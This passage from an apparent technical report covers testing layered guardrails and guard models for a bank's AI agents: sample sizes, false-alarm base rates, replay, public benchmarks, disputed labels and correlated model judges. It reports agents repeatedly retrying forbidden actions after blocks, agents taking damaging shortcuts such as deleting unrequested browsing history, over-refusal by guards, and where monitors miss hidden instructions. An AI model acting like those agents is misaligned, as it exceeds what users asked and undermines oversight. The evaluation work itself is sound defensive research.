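n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

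With p1 = 0.01 and p2 = 0.02, this gives about 2,300 labelled messages per group. If the bank has five languages, four agent roles and six policies, there are 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 groups. Measuring all of them this precisely takes about 278,000 labelled messages. At one minute per message, labelling them would take one person more than 4,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

Recall is even harder to measure from live traffic. To tell 90% recall from 80%, the bank needs about 200 violations in each group. If 0.04% of messages are violations, a random sample would need about 500,000 messages to contain that many. Having staff write test cases takes much less work, though the cases may not resemble real violations.

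There are several ways to reduce the work:

- The bank can compare languages across all roles and policies together, which takes about 11,600 labels for five languages. This could miss a problem that affects only one policy in Farsi, so the bank should sample high-risk combinations separately.
- It can use paired cases. If every message wrongly flagged in English is also wrongly flagged in Farsi, about 800 pairs are enough to tell 1% from 2%. If the errors are independent, it still needs about 2,300 pairs.
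- It can look for larger differences first. Telling 1% from 5% takes only about 280 messages per language.

Testing many groups also produces false findings. If the bank compares one group with each of the other 119 at the 5% level, about six will appear different even if all the real rates are equal. The bank should repeat the test on new messages before it changes a threshold for one language.

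### Translating first or judging the original

The bank could translate every message into English before the guard checks it, or have the guard check the original. Translating may work better because guards usually perform best in English, and the bank would maintain only one policy and one set of thresholds. The English scores in UbuntuGuard only partly support translating, because those dialogues were originally in English and so had no translation errors.

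*Not Safe for All* (2026) gives some evidence that translation can preserve the information a guard needs. It compared prompts for image generators with versions translated into another form and back. A moderation model gave both versions the same flag in 98.9% of the pairs. But all the scorers were automated, and translating a prompt back can restore a meaning that was unclear in the intermediate version.

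A literal translation can also make harmless text look like a violation. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) describes an Arabic phrase that expresses exaggerated frustration, much like "you've scared me off dating". Machine translation turned it into "You made me hate girls", which resembles hate speech. The opposite error is just as possible, since nothing in the phrase "warm a car" indicates theft to a guard that receives only the translation.

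Judging the original avoids these errors only if the guard understands the language. The same study found that GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting hateful memes when prompted in the local language. It attributes this to safety training centred on English, though the examples do not establish the cause.

Language-specific rules can help a guard judge text in its original language. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard that looks for confidential material in requests to coding agents. About a third of its test prompts were in Korean, and the most effective change during development was adding a rule that lists the Korean words used to mark a document as restricted. The test data was synthetic, but the result is still useful because a translator might render such a marking as an ordinary phrase.

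For most languages, the bank should start with a capable guard that judges the original message under the English policy, with added examples of local expressions. This keeps the customer's exact words and avoids the losses that many models showed with translated policies. If paired tests show that the guard does poorly in a language, translating the message first may work better, and the bank can check this by running the same pairs with and without translation.

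Using both methods on every message would catch more violations, but would cost more and raise more false alarms if either one could block. It makes more sense to translate only the messages the guard holds. An employee who doesn't read Farsi could then read the translation beside the original, and send the message to a Farsi-speaking colleague if the decision depended on a single phrase.

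## Testing a layered guardrail

When violations are rare, most of a guardrail's flags can be wrong, and the share that are wrong depends mainly on the false positive rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages to the bank is harmful and the guardrail has a recall of 95%. The table gives the counts per 100,000 messages at two false positive rates.

| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
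| Harmful messages caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 5 |
| Permissible messages flagged | 999 | 100 |
| Permissible messages passed | 98,901 | 99,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 49% |

At a 1% false positive rate, catching every harmful message would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. The bank would gain far more by reducing false alarms or by checking where harm is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions for this reason. If 1 in 100 large refund requests is fraudulent, 49% of flags on those requests are correct at the same false positive rate. The paper also advises reporting the share of correct flags for a range of violation rates, because nobody knows the real rate precisely.

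Combining detectors makes the problem worse by adding false alarms. In a study of AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times as many false positives as a single detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculated that if 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

The bank might try to work backwards from the flags to the real violation rate. The standard correction is

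real rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the table's first column, the guardrail flags 1.094% of messages, so the formula gives (1.094 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 0.1%. But if the false positive rate were really 0.9%, the answer would be 0.21%, and if it were 1.1%, the answer would be negative. When violations are this rare, the formula is too sensitive to the false positive rate to be useful.

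It also fails when recall is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that reviewed live conversations with transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If such a reviewer flags 10% of conversations, the real failure rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the reviewer's false positive rate. If it flags none, the bank learns almost nothing about the real failure rate.

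### Why separate scores do not predict the whole system

Suppose a bank's guard model catches 90 of 100 test violations. The bank then puts a lightweight filter in front of it. The filter stops 80 of the 100, all of which the guard would have caught too. The guard now receives only the other 20 violations and catches 10, so its recall in the live system is 50%, even though the model is the same. The whole system still misses 10 violations, so the filter saves some calls to the guard but adds false alarms without improving protection.

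Thresholds interact in the same way. If the bank raises the filter's threshold so that it stops only 60 violations, the guard receives 40 and catches 30. Its recall rises to 75%, again without any change to the guard. A team that looked only at the guard's logs would think the guard had improved.

Agents also react when a check blocks them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that compares each tool call with rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five agents each handled 278 customer-service tasks. When refusals gave no reason, the guardrail blocked 983 calls, and one small model tried each forbidden action almost twice on average. When refusals named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell to 719. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Testing the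 rules alone would not show these differences, because the rules give the same verdicts with both kinds of refusal.

*When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a feedback loop that testing each call separately would also miss. The guardrail in its experiments recorded each blocked call as a tool error and counted past errors toward blocking the next attempt. One block could therefore lead to many more, and agents completed fewer tasks. Making the guardrail back off reduced the blocking and reversed some of the drop in task completion.

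In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested the same guard on single actions and on whole tasks. They first asked guards to classify 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 79.9%. They then used it to guard an agent on 45 whole tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and a careless agent also deletes other browsing history.

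| Result | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A difference of two damaging runs out of 45 could easily be due to chance.

The 79.9% figure was misleading because it averaged easy and hard cases. The guard was right about every action from ordinary tasks but only half of the actions from tasks with a damaging shortcut. Actions from shortcut tasks made up 58 of the 324 actions in the first test and all of the actions in the second.

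### A test plan

No single test answers every question, so the bank should run several kinds, starting with the cheapest.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Each check's recall, false positive rate and delay | How the checks affect one another or the agent |
| Ablations, which remove one check at a time | How much each check adds to the others | Whether the result holds on different traffic |
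| Whole tasks, with harmless ones as controls | Whether violations fall and permitted work still gets done | How often either occurs among real customers |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Which past decisions would change | What the agent or customer would have done next |
| Staged release | Real reactions, workload and delays | Violations that nobody notices |

**Component tests** need many harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 permissible messages without a single false alarm. These messages should come from the bank's own traffic. Deliberately difficult messages would exaggerate the rate, so they belong in a separate test. *Evaluating Deception* recommends pairing each attack with a harmless case that has similar features. For example, the bank could pair a thief's urgent request to move money with the same request from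 a customer whose rent is due. A fixed set of attacks can overstate protection against attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

**Ablations** would expose the useless filter in the example above, since removing it leaves the misses at 10, while removing the guard raises them to 20. They also show which component produced a result, as in MAS-Guard's separate tests of its role charters. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that an assistant with guardrails completed 71% of its errands, while three plain models completed between 50% and 64%. The same assistant completed 70% without the guardrails, so they contributed almost nothing to the gain. The rest came from the software around the model, which kept task lists and set its own reminders.

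Removing one check at a time can mislead when two checks overlap. If both catch the same 30 violations, removing only one still leaves all 30 caught, and the bank might conclude that it needs neither. It should therefore also test the system with overlapping checks removed together.

**Whole-task tests** should run the same agent with and without the guardrail. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) plugs different guardrails into one fixed agent and measures how many unsafe instructions get past the guardrail, how many safe ones it blocks, how many safe tasks the agent completes and how much time the guardrail adds.

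A guardrail test needs to include harmless tasks, because a guardrail that blocks all work also blocks all attacks. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues set their guardrail to let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks in which the user gave the harmful instruction fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where harmless tasks rarely required changes to data, the success rate of these attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before. The telecom result is better evidence for the guardrail, because the overall drop in successful attacks came partly from blocking ordinary work.

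The test should check what the agent did, not what it reported. After each run, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan compared files, permissions and settings with what they should have been. For the double charge, the bank can check that the ledger contains one refund, of $40, applied to the right payment. The bank should count refunds that the guardrail blocked separately from those that the agent abandoned, because it would fix the two problems in different places.

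**Replay** runs a new version on old decisions. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 decisions and got the same verdict every time. This was possible because their rules are exact and the software had stored the facts as they stood at each decision. The bank would need to store those facts too. If it replayed an old refund against today's ledger, the rule would reject the refund because the bank has already paid it. With a guard model, the bank should first replay the old version against itself, as in the language tests, to measure how much the verdicts change at random.

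Once the new version of the guardrail gives a different verdict, the rest of the recording no longer reliably shows what the agent would do. Sankar and colleagues searched their recorded refusals for small corrections that would have made the calls permissible, such as refunding to the original payment method. They found such a correction for 88 of the 252 refusals that an edit to the call could have fixed. But the agents never received those corrections, so the replay cannot show how many more tasks they would have completed.

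**A staged release** starts with shadow mode and then enforces the new version for a small share of customers. The bank should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version, because a customer whose refund is blocked may otherwise try again and reach the other version. If 5% of 100,000 daily messages go to the new version, a 1% false positive rate produces about 50 false alarms a day, which is enough to notice quickly. Those messages include only about five violations a day, so at 95% recall the guardrail misses about one every four days. A first week with no known misses is therefore poor evidence that the guardrail catches violations.

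### What public benchmarks cover

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models from several suppliers. Artificial Analysis made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several models in the comparison, but says that it conducted the analysis independently. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three public sets:

| Set | Prompts | Contents |
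|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones |

XSTest tests for over-refusal, where a guard blocks safe requests because of how they sound, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The main score is the average F1 over the three sets. Artificial Analysis also plots recall against specificity (the share of safe prompts that a guard allows) so that buyers can choose which kind of error to accept.

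Neither measure predicts how many of the bank's flags will be correct. A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.91 on a set where 7% of prompts are violations, but 0.16 on traffic where 0.1% are violations. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are also too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, since a single false alarm is already 0.4%.

Artificial Analysis measured latency by timing 450 prompts per guard, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. This is a fair way to compare models on the same hardware, but it leaves out the delays from queues in heavy traffic. OpenAI's moderation model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so its latency is not directly comparable with the others.

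The comparison covers only prompts, not replies or tool calls. For guards that accept a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy and used it throughout, so the results do not show how well these guards follow a bank's own rules. Artificial Analysis lists agents, longer conversations and policies supplied at run time as areas for future benchmarks. *GuardSet-X* (2025) also criticizes many benchmarks for using improvised risk categories instead of written policies.

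A guardrail's score on one kind of violation may not carry over to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the hidden instructions in AgentDojo, with false positive rates of 9% and 10% respectively.

### Whether a guard works on another log format

Guards for agents read a log of messages, tool calls and results, and the log format differs between agent frameworks. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards trained on one kind of input work on others. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on three tests. ATBench contains long agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with written policies, and DynaBench is the dialogue test described earlier.

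| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard, 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard is the best of these guards on its own benchmark and the worst on ATBench, although both benchmarks consist of agent logs. A bank that chose it for its score of 87.6 on its own benchmark could find that it misses nearly everything it should catch in the bank's logs. Format could explain the different results, but so could the policies and kinds of harm, which also vary across the three tests.

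UniGuard is an attempt to fix this through training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and had a model rewrite each one in several forms, including a conversation, logs from a single agent and logs from several agents. They then trained Qwen3Guard's smallest model to treat different versions of a case alike. Its average F1 on the three tests rose by 45 points to 66.4, and was 20.5 points lower without the part of the training that matched the versions. Even 66.4 is a modest score, close to what a guardrail would get by flagging everything on a balanced test.

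Thresholds transferred even less well than accuracy. The team chose a confidence threshold at which UniGuard would decide at least 80% of the development cases itself and send the rest for review. On the new tests, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases without training to calibrate its confidence, and 73% to 78% with it. With the uncalibrated guard, a bank that planned for staff to review a fifth of cases could have to review about three fifths after its agent's logs changed.

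### Disputed labels

All these rates depend on labels that people or models assigned, and labellers often disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several language models labelled BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

Wrong labels distort test results most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are real violations, and labellers also mark 0.5% of the permissible messages as violations by mistake. About 600 messages are then labelled as violations, but only 100 of them are real. A perfect guard would flag only those 100, so its measured recall would be about 17%.

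Rankings of models are more stable than individual labels, but they become less stable as more models are compared. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) asked different groups of people which of two answers was better. Many labels differed between groups, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. Jha calculates that with twenty models, at least one would almost certainly change places. A stable ranking may be enough to choose a guard, but the bank sets thresholds and writes regression tests from individual labels.

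The simplest remedy is to have two people label each important case independently and keep a record of their disagreements. Deleting the disputed cases makes the test easier and makes every guard look better. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) instead calls a case clearly safe or unsafe only when its labelling models all agree, and uses intermediate levels to mark disagreement. The bank could report results separately for clear and disputed cases, and check whether a vague clause caused the disputes.

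### Judges that make the guard's mistakes

Language models are much cheaper than human labellers, but a model judge can hide a guard's errors if it makes the same ones. Suppose the guard and the judge each miss 10 of 100 violations, so the guard's true recall is 90%. If their errors are independent, they miss about one violation in common. The guard then catches 81 of the 90 violations the judge recognises, and its measured recall is also 90%. If they miss eight in common, the guard catches 88 of the 90, and its measured recall is 98%.

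*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect in tests with known answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models. The paper recommends checking each judge-model pair against correct answers, because no single correction will work for every pair.

As in Yang's tests, adding judges from other companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges based on GPT, Claude and Grok models were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that shared errors persisted with each supplier's more capable models.

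Judges can also lack independence from what they are judging. NVIDIA reports that its safety training raised a model's content-safety score from 88% to 94%, as judged by two guard models. NVIDIA made one of the judges and the test set used with it. The other judge and its test set came from outside NVIDIA, which makes the result more credible. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, the judge was one of the five models under test. When they reviewed 88 runs that it had flagged, they found that it had ignored evidence in some of them, including 18 in which the agent had turned on roaming for a customer who was abroad.

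Statistical checks are not enough to validate a model judge. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that its ranking of models hardly changed, but it acknowledges that this does not test for systematic bias. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels, which found that the judges became much less reliable on unfamiliar data. The bank should have people label a few hundred cases, including some that both the guard and the judge passed, and use a model judge only for the kinds of case where it agrees with their labels.

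### Repeated runs

Agents vary between runs, so a single run with a guardrail and a single run without one may differ by chance. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once per setting. Their largest model failed 43 tasks with explained refusals that it solved with unexplained ones. The explanations cannot have caused 35 of those failures, because the agent never received a refusal in those runs.

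*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested a guardrail that consists of instructions to the agent rather than a separate check. Each of 100 coding tasks was run three times with the guardrail and three times without, starting from a fresh copy of the software each time. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour was 69.0% without the guardrail and 26.7% with it. Three runs per task reduce some of the noise in an average over many tasks, but they are too few to show that the agent follows the rules on any one task. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its attempts at a task, all three runs will be clean 73% of the time. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

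The bank also learns less from rerunning a task than from running a new one. Three hundred runs of 100 tasks can't reveal a problem that arises only in a task outside those 100.

### Regression tests

A regression test repeats old cases after a change to find out whether anything that worked has stopped working. The bank's set should include every past mistake it has fixed, a harmless counterpart for each, and cases on both sides of every limit, such as refunds of $50 and $51. What it needs to repeat depends on the change:

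| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A clause in the policy | Cases near the new limit, exceptions that refer to the clause, and whole tasks that use it |
| The guard model | All component tests, the thresholds, each language, and whether the software can still read the verdicts |
| A new detector | False alarms and delay for the whole system, and violations that only this detector catches |
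| The agent's model | Whole tasks, because the guard will receive different actions |
| A tool or the log format | Exact rules that use the tool's fields, and the guard's scores on the new logs |

A supplier may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the bank should run a small test set every day, even when it has changed nothing itself.

Exact rules should give the expected verdict in every case. For a guard model, the bank has to compare verdicts case by case, as in the paired language tests. Suppose a new version corrects 12 old mistakes and makes four new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the net gain of eight is weak evidence of an improvement. If one of the four new mistakes releases another customer's account number, the bank should reject the version regardless of the net gain.

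The test set also becomes less informative each time someone rewrites a clause until the old cases pass, because the clause has then been fitted to those cases and the result is a weaker guide to how it handles new ones. The team should keep some cases that nobody uses for corrections, and regularly replace them with cases from recent traffic.
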